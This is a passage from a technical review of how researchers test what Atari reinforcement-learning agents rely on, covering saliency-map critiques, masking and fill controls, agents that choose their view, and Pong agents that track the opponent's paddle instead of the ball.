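Gleave and colleagues checked the effect of hiding the opponent by counting wins. Most researchers who published saliency maps of Atari agents made no such check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in total. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas of the map, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Four of the untested claims were made by Greydanus and colleagues about Pong.

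Some of the claims could not have failed a test. Zahavy and colleagues had written that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove them wrong. Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B

X is a set of objects on the screen, R is something the network represents, and B is a behaviour an observer can check. In Pong, X could be the left paddle, R its height, and B hitting the ball towards the part of the court the paddle has left open. A researcher can move the left paddle and see whether the agent aims somewhere else.

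Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game rather than editing the image. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The altered game draws its own screen, so the agent receives an image that the game can produce, unlike a screen with a blurred or grey patch. They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. For each altered state they made a gradient map, a blur map and an object map, which records the effect of painting over one whole object.

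One experiment in Breakout tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. It shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, and the bright spot on the tunnel in the saliency map was expected to move with it. Instead, the spot faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. Because the experiment measured the map rather than the agent's aim, it undermines the evidence for the claim but does not show that the claim is false.

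The Amidar maps marked the displayed score almost as brightly as the player. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the score. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. Over the first 1,000 steps, the agent's reward differed from normal in all four conditions, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed its performance. The brightness of the score on the maps followed nearly the same course in every condition as in normal play. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant, though weak. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the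 score display, but their brightness gave almost no indication of how much reward the agent would lose.

The last test examined whether enemies light up as they approach the player, as they seemed to. During ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat brighter in the blur maps, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The original pattern was probably caused by something else that varied during play, perhaps the player's position in the maze.

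Changing the game still leaves some problems with unfamiliar input. An agent that has only seen the score rise steadily may fail when the score jumps around, even though the game could draw that screen.

### Discounting changes unrelated to the chosen action

The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues add up the changes in all of the network's policy outputs. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argued that this sum highlights objects unrelated to the action the agent took. In their chess example, a bishop traps a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked it as important, although it plays no part in the tactic.

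Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), starts by turning the action values into shares that sum to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

It then computes Δp = P(s, a\*) − P(m(s), a\*), the share that the chosen action a\* loses when a part of the observation is masked. A change that raises or lowers all actions equally gives Δp = 0. Next, the method leaves out a\*, recomputes the shares of the remaining actions, and measures how far the mask has changed them. The measure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The score combines the two parts:

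K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. The table shows worked examples for three invented masks. The agent's action values are normally (2, 1, 0), so it chooses the first action.

| Values after masking | Half the squared change | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
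| (2, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA rightly ignores the mask that raises every value by 1. Its treatment of (2, 1, 3) is more debatable. That mask makes the agent switch to the third action, yet SARFA lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.48 because the mask changed the value of an action other than the chosen one. In a two-player game, an opponent often matters because it makes an alternative action worse. For example, if a Pong agent avoids aiming low because of the left paddle's position, hiding the paddle raises the value of aiming low, and SARFA treats part of that effect as irrelevant.

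Puri and colleagues applied SARFA to the Pong agent and frames that Greydanus and colleagues had released. The new maps were more tightly focused, but Puri and colleagues presented them only as illustrations and took their measurements in chess. Forty club-level players each worked on fifteen puzzles, some with maps drawn for the chess engine Stockfish. They solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA maps, and 40.8% with maps computed by the earlier formula. SARFA's maps also agreed well with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. These results show that the maps match how people think about chess, but not that they match what determines a program's move.

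### A benchmark for fidelity

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), Huber, Limmer and André set out to measure that second kind of match, called fidelity, without human judges. They compared five ways of drawing maps:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a solid colour and records the change in the chosen action's value.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method.
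- SARFA can use either kind of mask.
- RISE covers many random regions at once, thousands of times over if need be, and gives each pixel the average output of the runs in which it stayed visible.
- LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches were visible.

The agents played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, so the benchmark contains neither Pong nor any other contest between two players.

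To test fidelity, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test, which starts with a completely masked screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, beginning with those the map scored highest. If the map is right, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They rejected the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first, because it was too similar to the way these maps are made. They ran the insertion test with black and with random pixels as the fill, and for two outputs, the action value and the advantage. The results for Ms. Pac-Man, averaged over 1,000 states, show how much these choices affect the scores. The last column is for a map of random numbers.

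| Output and fill | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME variant | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Action value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

No method was best overall. With a black fill, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game but Breakout, and Occlusion Sensitivity was generally strong for the action value. With a random-pixel fill, both did worse than the random map in Ms. Pac-Man. When Huber and colleagues redrew the Occlusion maps with grey patches instead of black ones, the score for the action value with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but performance with a black fill fell to about the level of a random map. A map made with one fill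 therefore shows the agent's sensitivity to that fill and may show little else. SARFA's ranking is also uncertain because the benchmark's appendix defines K as the divergence itself, which would reward the irrelevant changes that SARFA is meant to discount, though this may only be a misprint.

Huber and colleagues separately tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrew the maps each time. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what those layers learned. Most methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into action values, was randomized. Replacing the blur with black patches made no real difference. Counting only the chosen action instead of all actions largely fixed the problem, which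 supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the formula.

### Masks drawn by a trained network

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a second network, VisionMask, to draw the masks instead of using fixed rules to hide patches. VisionMask receives the agent's observation and produces one mask for each possible action. Training adjusts VisionMask, but not the agent, toward several goals. The agent should choose its original action when it receives only the pixels that this action's mask keeps, and should not choose it from the pixels kept by the other masks. The pixels outside a mask should make all actions about equally probable. A penalty on mask area stops VisionMask from keeping the whole picture.

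In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with the blur method, SARFA, LIME, RISE and Explainer. Explainer also trains a network to draw masks, but for image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of test frames in which the agent chose the same action from the masked picture as from the full one.

| Environment | Blur | SARFA | LIME | RISE | Explainer | VisionMask |
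|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 16.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 90.1 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom (3D shooter) | 75.2 | 76.1 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Highway-env (driving) | 92.7 | 97.6 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 95.0 | 98.1 |

VisionMask also had the best insertion score in all six environments and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros, where RISE was slightly ahead (18.9 against 20.4; lower is better). The margins were often small. In VizDoom, for example, VisionMask's insertion score was 18.1 and Explainer's was 17.6.

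The accuracy figures make VisionMask look better than it is, because its training rewarded masks that led this same agent to choose the same action. The test used new frames but kept the agent. Blur and SARFA maps rate patches one at a time and were not designed as masks. RISE also benefits from the test, because its maps give nearly every pixel a similar score. Using one as a mask therefore hides very little, which helps explain why the agent often keeps its action.

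Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask more directly in several examples by erasing an object it had marked. In one Mario scene, erasing a brick wall changed the agent's action from a jump to an accelerated jump. Erasing the ground behind Mario changed nothing, which shows that the agent did not react to just any damage to the picture. But these are selected scenes, with no count of how often such a test succeeds.

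### What to put in place of the hidden part

All of these methods except the gradient maps depend on a fill value. Zuo and colleagues compared four in Super Mario Bros. Filling with the scene's background colour gave an insertion score of 67.5, against 51.7 for black, 54.5 for the average colour of the dataset and 56.9 for a blur. For the deletion score, black was best. The choice matters just as much when a researcher hides one chosen object. Suppose we hide the left paddle in Pong:

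| Fill | What the agent receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark shape, unless the court is black too | The shape acts as a new object |
| Mean of many frames | A faint smear along the paddle's whole track | The agent has never met such a smear |
| Blur | A fainter paddle in the same place | The position is still readable |
| Frozen | A paddle that never moves | It contradicts the rest of the game |
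| Resampled | A paddle from another moment of play | It may not fit the ball's position |

Resampling, which seems the most natural choice, replaces the opponent's position o with a position o′ drawn from recorded play. We then average |π(u, o) − π(u, o′)| over many draws, where u is the rest of the observation. Each o′ is a position that the paddle really takes, but because the left paddle follows the ball, a random draw often produces a combination that the agent has never seen, such as a ball at the top with the paddle at the bottom. We could avoid this by drawing only from moments when the ball was in the same place, but then o′ is nearly the same as o, and even an agent that relies entirely on the paddle will hardly change its action. When two objects almost always move together, any fill that separates them will produce a screen that doesn't look like ordinary play.

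Researchers can control for the choice of fill, meaning the pixels that replace a hidden object, by repeating the experiment with several fills. If hiding the paddle lowers the agent's score by 15 points with a black fill but by only 1 point with a resampled one, most of the 15-point drop is due to the fill rather than the missing paddle.

### Telling lost information from unfamiliar input

To find out whether an agent fails because it lacks information or because the picture is strange, a researcher can place a mask of equal area somewhere that should not matter. If m is the mask over the left paddle and c is the control mask, the quantity of interest is

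J(π∘c) − J(π∘m)

the number of points that hiding the paddle costs beyond what an equally large disturbance costs. The control has a trap. If the fill is the background colour, a mask over empty court changes no pixels, so it is bound to be harmless. The control mask has to change the picture about as much as the real one, for instance by erasing a paddle-sized piece of a side wall. It should also move as the paddle does if the real mask moves.

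A second, motionless opponent can also be used to test the mask. If hiding it lowers the agent's performance as much as hiding an active opponent does, the mask itself is probably causing the drop. This was the case for the kicker that almost stopped scoring when a limp goalkeeper was hidden.

Another option is to train an agent with random objects sometimes missing, so that a missing paddle is no longer unfamiliar. Removing the paddle then shows more clearly whether this agent relies on it, but the result may not apply to the original agent, because the new one may have learned to do without the paddle during training.

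### Masks that give away what they hide

A mask that follows an object can reveal the object's position. If a black square covers Pong's ball and moves with it, the agent still receives a small moving shape at the right height. A researcher who sees the agent play on as before may conclude that it didn't need the ball, when it was following the square. This error leads researchers to underestimate reliance on the object, whereas unfamiliar input usually leads them to overestimate it.

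A mask that moves with an object can reveal the object's position to the agent. A fixed mask avoids this problem. For example, a researcher can hide the left paddle by covering the entire column in which it moves, in every frame of the stack. If the mask has to move, as it does when hiding the ball, the researcher can test whether the agent relies on it by erasing the ball and moving a black square along a different path. An agent that follows the square has been using the mask's position to track the ball.

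VisionMask needs a similar control because the network that draws the mask receives the complete picture. It could learn to draw outlines that push the agent towards the right action, whether or not the agent normally uses the pixels inside them. To check this, a researcher could keep the mask's outline but fill it with pixels from another frame. If the agent still chooses the original action, the outline is causing that choice.

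### Cues that can replace each other

Masking can also fail when the same information appears in two places. Suppose an agent's output is max(x, y), where the cues x and y both equal 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Someone testing one cue at a time would conclude that neither matters. Puri and colleagues listed this among the limitations of SARFA, which scores each part of the picture separately.

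The control is to mask the cues separately and then together. Let L(A) be the points lost when A is hidden, and compare

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

If a hypothetical Pong agent averages 17 normally and with either the ball or the left paddle hidden, but −20 with both hidden, this quantity is 37. A large positive value means that the cues can replace each other. A negative value means that the losses overlap, as when the agent needs both cues and fails if it loses one. The number of combinations doubles with every added cue, so this works only for a few candidate cues. RISE and LIME partly avoid the problem of interchangeable cues because they hide many regions at once and sometimes remove both cues by chance, which the blur method never does.

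Masking both cues shows that they are interchangeable, but not which one the agent normally follows. Testing that requires a game where the cues conflict, such as a version of Pong where the left paddle no longer tracks the ball.

### Changing the network instead of the picture

Researchers can avoid showing an agent strange pictures by removing a feature from inside its network instead. In 2020, a research team did this with an agent for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. The team used an attribution method to trace the agent's value estimate back to a hidden layer, where they found a pattern of activity that appeared to detect buzzsaws. They then changed the next layer's weights so that this pattern had no effect.

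After the first edit, the agent failed 12.76% of 10,000 levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes stayed as rare as before. A second edit, aimed at enemies moving left, raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can change direction. The unchanged failure rates serve as a control, as an equal-area mask does, because general damage to the network would have raised them too.

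The team also ran the original agent with the buzzsaws made invisible, and it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent failed this way much less often, so its network must have had another way to detect buzzsaws, which the attribution had missed.

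## Agents that see only one strip of the screen at a time, 2021 and 2022

Researchers can avoid giving the agent unfamiliar input by applying the mask from the start of training. The score then measures training reliance, which is whether the visible part of the screen holds enough information for the agent to learn the game.

If an agent trained without the left third of the Pong screen averages a return of 20, agents don't need that third to play well. If another agent, trained with only the left third visible, averages 5, that third still supplies some useful information on its own, perhaps because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. A low score is harder to interpret, because the visible part may hold too little information or the agent may not have learned to use it in the time allowed.

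### Choosing a strip in Pong

In 2021, a research team trained a Pong agent that saw only one third of the screen at a time. Masks that divided the screen vertically or horizontally hid the rest, and the agent learned both how to move and which mask to use. The team was interested in games such as StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map and have to decide where to look. They found that a relatively simple network could learn to make that decision in Pong.

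An agent's choice of strip can show which player it watches only if the strips are side by side. On a screen 160 pixels wide, three such strips are each about 53 pixels wide. The right strip holds the agent's own paddle, the left strip holds the opponent's, and the middle strip holds only the ball as it passes. Three strips stacked from top to bottom each span the full width of the court, so either paddle can be in any of them, and a preference for one strip shows only which height the agent watches.

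When the ball is in the left strip, an agent may look there just to follow the ball. When the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle, the opponent's paddle is the only moving object on the left, so a look there is better evidence that the agent is watching that paddle.

An agent that chooses its view needs actions for selecting a strip as well as for moving the paddle. With three paddle movements and three strips, a designer can give the network one output for each of the nine combinations, or two separate groups of three outputs. Shang and Ryoo (2023) compared the two designs in 26 Atari games in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* and found that agents with one output per combination learned poorly.

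Looking also pays off later than moving. A look chosen at step t changes what the agent sees at step t + 1, which changes its next movement and therefore the reward after that. Göransson and Krueger (2023), in *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor*, built this delay into the training of two separate outputs:

δ_move = Rₜ₊₁ + γV_move(sₜ₊₁) − V_move(sₜ)

δ_look = Rₜ₊₂ + γV_look(sₜ₊₁) − V_look(sₜ)

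Each δ measures how much better the outcome was than the agent had predicted, and training makes a choice more probable when its δ is positive. The only difference is that the δ for the look uses the reward from the following step.

Their agents played Pong and Breakout about as well as full-screen agents while receiving about a fifth as many pixels, though training took roughly five times as long. This is little evidence about which side of the screen an agent needs, because one of the windows that achieved this reduction covered 77% of the screen (70 by 70 pixels out of 80 by 80). It kept only every second pixel in each direction. A smaller, sharper window of 50 by 50 pixels did worse in Breakout, even though it contained twice as many pixels.

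### Pong through a glimpse

*Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Querido, Sardinha and Melo, 2023) reports the clearest published scores for a Pong agent that chooses its view. The agent picks a point on the screen and receives a glimpse centred on it. The best version of the glimpse has three square patches, 40, 80 and 160 pixels wide, with the larger two shrunk to 40 by 40. The area around the chosen point is sharp and the rest is blurred, as in human vision. A glimpse contains 4,800 pixel values, compared with 33,600 for the full screen.

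One part of the network chooses the paddle's movement and another chooses the next point to look at. Each has its own memory of earlier glimpses. Querido and colleagues trained every agent in three runs of 15 million steps each and tested it over 100 games per run.

| Agent | What it receives | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Full screen, no memory | Last four frames | 20.83 |
| Full screen, with memory | One frame | 19.85 |
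| Chosen glimpse, 1 patch | 160 × 160 pixels, sharp | 6.95 |
| Chosen glimpse, 2 patches | 80 × 80 pixels each | 6.64 |
| Chosen glimpse, 3 patches | 40 × 40 pixels each | 19.82 |
| Chosen glimpse, 4 patches | 20 × 20 pixels each | −15.77 |
| Random glimpse, 3 patches | 40 × 40 pixels each | −20.16 |

In Pong, the agent with three patches matched the full-screen agent with memory, while an agent given random glimpses of the same size lost almost every point. The researchers concluded that where the agent looks matters in Pong. In Space Invaders, an agent scored 467 with random glimpses and 544 with chosen ones, so its choice of view is weak evidence of what it needs.

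The scores also depend on how easily an agent learns from its view. The single sharp patch contains everything in the three-patch glimpse, but agents using it scored 13 points less because two of the three runs were still improving when training ended. With two patches, two runs reached about 19 and the third hardly won a point. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent needed information from outside its view.

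The trained agent mostly looked slightly above the centre of the screen rather than at either paddle. Querido and colleagues point out that it must get the paddles' positions from the blurred part of the glimpse, and that a person would probably watch the ball and their own paddle. The agent could hardly have won without knowing where its own paddle was, so it would be a mistake to conclude from where it looked that it ignored both players.

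This is possible because of the shape of the glimpse. The widest patch is 160 pixels across, the same width as the screen, and the agent's software moves any patch that would run over the edge back inside, so the widest patch always covers the court from left to right. Wherever the agent looks, it receives a blurred image of both sides. Its choice affects only which area is sharp and which rows near the top or bottom are missing. A mask that blacks out two thirds of the screen is a much stricter test.

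The agent may look at the centre because a steady view is easier to use, rather than because the centre is informative. The part of the network that moves the paddle doesn't receive the coordinates of the glimpse, so a still object seems to move when the view jumps. The random agent's view jumps at every step, which may explain some of its failure. The comparison doesn't include an agent with its view fixed at the centre, which would have separated the effect of the jumping from the effect of where the agent looks.

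The other reason is that the central gaze in Pong may be left over from the start of training, with nothing later pushing the agent to change it. The network outputs an average position, and the software picks the actual point from a bell curve of fixed spread around it. In the driving game CarRacing, the points where the agent looked formed a similar round cluster early in training and spread out only later.

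### Mask Atari

*Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (Shao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that hides the Atari screen except for the part inside a movable window. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent doesn't see the full state.) At each step, the agent chooses a game action and moves the window in one of eight directions. Researchers can set the window's size and speed, add more windows, or show the area outside it at low resolution instead of hiding it.

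The standard window is 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30% of the screen, and moves 50 pixels per frame. Shao and colleagues based these values on the eyesight of a person sitting one metre from a 27-inch monitor. They trained agents for 10 million steps on ten games, none of which was Pong or another two-player game. The table gives the scores for the four games in which they varied the window. Unless a column is marked otherwise, the scores are for one window of the standard size and speed.

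| Game | Random play | Full screen | Size 70 | Standard | Size 130 | Speed 10 | Speed 30 | Two windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 719 | 1,786 | 1,039 | 1,990 | 2,522 | 1,452 | 1,556 | 1,587 |
| BeamRider | 364 | 5,215 | 430 | 427 | 1,498 | 454 | 413 | 423 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 4,541 | 3,308 | 2,955 | 3,939 | 3,252 | 2,834 | 3,322 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,239 | 451 | 926 | 1,588 | 837 | 1,241 | 1,390 |

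Window size affected scores the most. The largest window, which covers half the screen, gave the best masked score in every game. Window speed had a smaller and less consistent effect. Adding a second window helped in two games, hurt in Asteroids and made no real difference in BeamRider. The researchers suspect that a second window shows the agent more but also makes learning harder, because each movement of one window can be combined with any movement of the other.

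BeamRider shows why window size can matter so much. The player's ship is at the bottom of the screen, and enemy ships fire from about 100 pixels away. With the standard window on its own ship, the agent sees bullets arrive but not the ships that fire them. A 130-pixel window can show both at once, and with it the score more than tripled. The agent could have gotten the same information by moving the smaller window back and forth, but it did not learn to do so. Its score of 427 with that window, close to that of random play, therefore shows that this learning method did not find a way to play with 30% of the screen, not that 30% is too little.

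The smaller differences deserve little weight because each entry is a single average, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, and two masked agents in Asteroids beat the full-screen agent. The window's speed in the main results is also uncertain. The paper gives 50 pixels per frame as the standard, but the masked scores for these four games in the ten-game results are identical to those at 10 pixels per frame. The other main results, including a drop from 5,173 to 187 in the climbing game Q\*bert, may also come from the slower window. Shao and colleagues didn't test a window that stays still or moves at random, so the scores don't show how much the agents gained by choosing where to move it.

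### Why an agent might not look at its opponent

If an agent rarely looks at the opponent's side, it is tempting to conclude that it doesn't need the information there. To see when this follows, let h be everything the agent remembers, v the content of a strip it could look at, and U(a) the return from action a. For an agent that thinks only about its next movement, the look is worth

G = E[maxₐ E[U(a) | h, v]] − maxₐ E[U(a) | h]

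which is the expected return if the agent chooses its movement after looking, minus the expected return if it chooses from memory. An ideal agent looks at the strip with the largest G.

G is zero when the content could not change the agent's best movement. This may well be true of the left paddle in Pong, since Delfosse and colleagues' agents played just as well when trained without the opponent in their list of objects. But those agents still received the ball's position everywhere on the court. A mask over the left strip hides the ball as well as the paddle, so seeing the strip could help the agent even if seeing the paddle would not.

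G is also zero when the agent can already predict what it would see. The scripted opponent follows the ball, so an agent that has seen the ball leave its own paddle can predict roughly where the left paddle will go. It may use that predicted position to choose its next shot without ever looking at that paddle.

Memory has a similar effect. Shang and Ryoo gave their agents a memory that pieces together the last three views. In a version trained only on the game's own rewards, the memory raised the overall score from 0.231 to 0.421, where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees the full screen. An agent can evidently use what it saw a moment ago after it looks away. Working with still images, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) found in *FoAViS* that a network trained to choose its own points of view tended not to return to places it had just examined. An agent that rarely looks at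 part of the screen may therefore have needed only one look.

An agent may never look at a strip with a large G, because it can choose only one strip at a time. If looking at its own side is always worth 0.05 points and looking at the opponent's side is always worth 0.04, the ideal agent would look at its own side 100% of the time and at the opponent's side 0% of the time, although the two sides are almost equally valuable.

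Where real agents look also depends on what their training rewards. Shang and Ryoo's full method adds a reward for views from which a second network can infer the action the agent has just taken. The agent's own body is usually the best evidence of that action, so the extra reward favours views of the agent's own side whether or not the game's rewards do. Trained on the game's rewards alone, the agent chose views only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.421 compared with 0.367 for random views. Adding the extra reward and a rule that balances it against the game's rewards raised the score to 0.805. In Boxing, a game between two fighters, the trained view tended to follow the agent or another object of interest, but the extra reward makes this poor evidence of what the agent needed to see to win.

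Retraining under different conditions can separate these explanations. If a Pong agent trained without the left strip scores as well as before, the strip was unnecessary, or the agent could predict what it needed from the rest of the screen. If the score falls, the agent's rare looks to the left were useful. Removing the agent's memory would show whether it had been relying on earlier looks, although this also makes it harder to judge the ball's direction. Training against a left paddle that moves unpredictably would test whether the agent rarely looked left because its opponent was scripted. If it then looked left more often while the ball was at its own paddle, that would suggest this explanation is right.

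The agent has to learn again each time because how it looks and how it uses what it sees develop together. Hassler and colleagues gave the learned sequences of looks to networks that had trained on random views, and these networks still did worse than ones that had learned to look and to recognise images at the same time. The value of a strip therefore depends partly on the network that processes it. For example, an agent that never learned to use its opponent's position gains nothing from a strip that shows it.

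## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, 2021 to 2025

A Pong agent that uses its opponent's side of the screen may be using the scripted left paddle to find the ball rather than to learn about the opponent. Neuwirth and Riley (2021) came across this in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* while building an interactive exhibit in which visitors would play Pong against a trained network.

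The researchers wrote their own version of Pong so that a person could take over the left paddle, and they programmed two opponents for training. Both opponents moved towards the ball's height while it was travelling towards them. When it was travelling towards the agent, the constant tracker kept following it, as the Atari opponent does, while the part-time tracker moved up or down at random.

The agent was a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. After about 6,000 rounds of training against the constant tracker, it often won with 21 points. Against the part-time tracker, the same kind of network never scored more than 15, even after 10,000 rounds. When Neuwirth and Riley had the agent trained against the constant tracker play the part-time tracker and humans, it did no better than random play. They concluded that it had probably used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the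 ball's position.

They give no scores for these last games, but the design of the two opponents supports their interpretation. The opponents differ only while the ball is moving toward the agent, when the agent has to decide where to put its own paddle. An opponent whose paddle wanders off during that time should also be easier to beat, so the agent was probably failing to return the ball at all.

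The ball was also hard to detect. The network received the difference between two successive frames at half resolution, and the ball was only 2 pixels wide. In early versions, the ball sometimes vanished from the input because the game had drawn it in the same place twice or because shrinking the picture had erased it. Neuwirth and Riley fixed those faults and later tried a larger ball, 6 pixels wide according to their text and 8 according to a caption. The agent trained with the larger ball was the best in the study and could play competitively against a person. The other settings stayed the same, apparently including the constant tracker. If so, the network could still have followed the opponent's paddle, but it did so less once the ball was easier to see.

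### A decision tree that compares the two paddles

Delfosse and colleagues found the same shortcut in Atari Pong in 2024. They described the opponent's habit of following the ball as previously unknown, although Neuwirth and Riley had already mentioned it. Delfosse and colleagues had much more detailed evidence, because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read.

In such an agent, a program extracts the positions of the ball and paddles from the game's memory. Fixed functions turn these positions into numbers such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network then trains for 20 million frames to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, an algorithm replaces the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that copies the network's choices.

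For one Pong position, Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through the tree that led to the chosen action. The path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. To see why this worked, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the left paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

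A rough calculation shows how useful such a cue is. With a correlation of r = 0.996, a straight-line guess of the ball's height from the paddle's height leaves a typical error of

√(1 − r²) ≈ 0.09

times the ball's ordinary spread. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a court 156 pixels high, that spread (the standard deviation) is about 45 pixels, so the typical error is 4 pixels. The agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels either way from its centre. An agent that knew nothing but the opponent's height could therefore return most balls. It would have more trouble hitting the ball with the outermost 3 pixels of its paddle, as the winning shot requires, unless the opponent lags behind the ball in a regular way that the agent can correct for.

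The correlation may be lower in a skilled agent's games, because the left paddle can't keep up with a steep shot. This matters less when the ball is coming back, which is when the agent most needs to know the ball's height, because the opponent's paddle was just at that height to hit it.

Delfosse and colleagues suggested that agents prefer the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. This could explain the behaviour of agents that receive pixels, but it is less convincing for the readable agents, which received object positions from the game's memory rather than the picture.

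The tree is limited evidence about other agents. When two numbers are almost interchangeable, a tiny difference can decide which one a tree-building algorithm picks, so the tree may use only the opponent where the original network used both the opponent and the ball. Pixel agents also have no tree to read, so Delfosse and colleagues had to change the game to find out whether these agents used the same shortcut.

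### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

Only the invisible-opponent variant, in which the left paddle is hidden but keeps playing, reduced both the pixel agents and the readable agents to random play. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, which learns action values, did about as badly. One of them easily beat the normal opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible.

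The usual objection to this result is that the agents had never seen a court with only one paddle. The stopped-opponent variant addresses this by keeping the left paddle visible. The paddle freezes after returning the ball and moves again only after the agent has hit the ball back.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* how they made a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball moves towards the agent. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they changed values in the console's memory while the game was running. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting the other moves the paddle. At every step, their software compares the ball's position with its previous one. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the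 software returns the opponent's paddle to the height where the paddle last hit the ball.

Every object is now on the screen in its usual shape and colour, and the ball moves as it does in the original game. The opponent is no stronger, and probably weaker, since it starts its next move from wherever it stopped. An agent that follows the ball should therefore score no lower. Blüml and colleagues prefer variants that people find no harder than the original, because a lower score on a harder game might only show that an agent adapts badly. Human players did about as well against the stopped opponent as against the normal one.

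In Delfosse and colleagues' HackAtari study, pixel agents trained with PPO averaged a return of 16.0 against the normal opponent and −12.6 against the stopped one. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the stopped opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the variant can be won.

A return of −12.6 means the agent won about 8 points for every 21 it lost, which is bad but well above random play. Stopping the opponent might do less damage than hiding it for at least two reasons. A flat shot arrives near the height at which the opponent hit it, so an agent that follows a frozen paddle will still catch some balls. The agent may also win points more easily against an opponent that reacts late. The return therefore probably understates how much worse the agent became at catching the ball.

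Freezing the opponent still gives the agent some unfamiliar input, because the left paddle no longer moves with the ball. But this would not affect an agent that ignored the left paddle, so the failure shows that the paddle influences the agent's decisions. It is harder to tell from the score whether the agent follows the paddle or is only confused by it. Recording the position of the agent's paddle at each miss would settle this, because an agent that follows the opponent should end up near the height of the frozen paddle.

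### How the fill value can reverse the verdict

An invented example illustrates how much can depend on what replaces the opponent in the agent's input. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height

w · ball + (1 − w) · opponent

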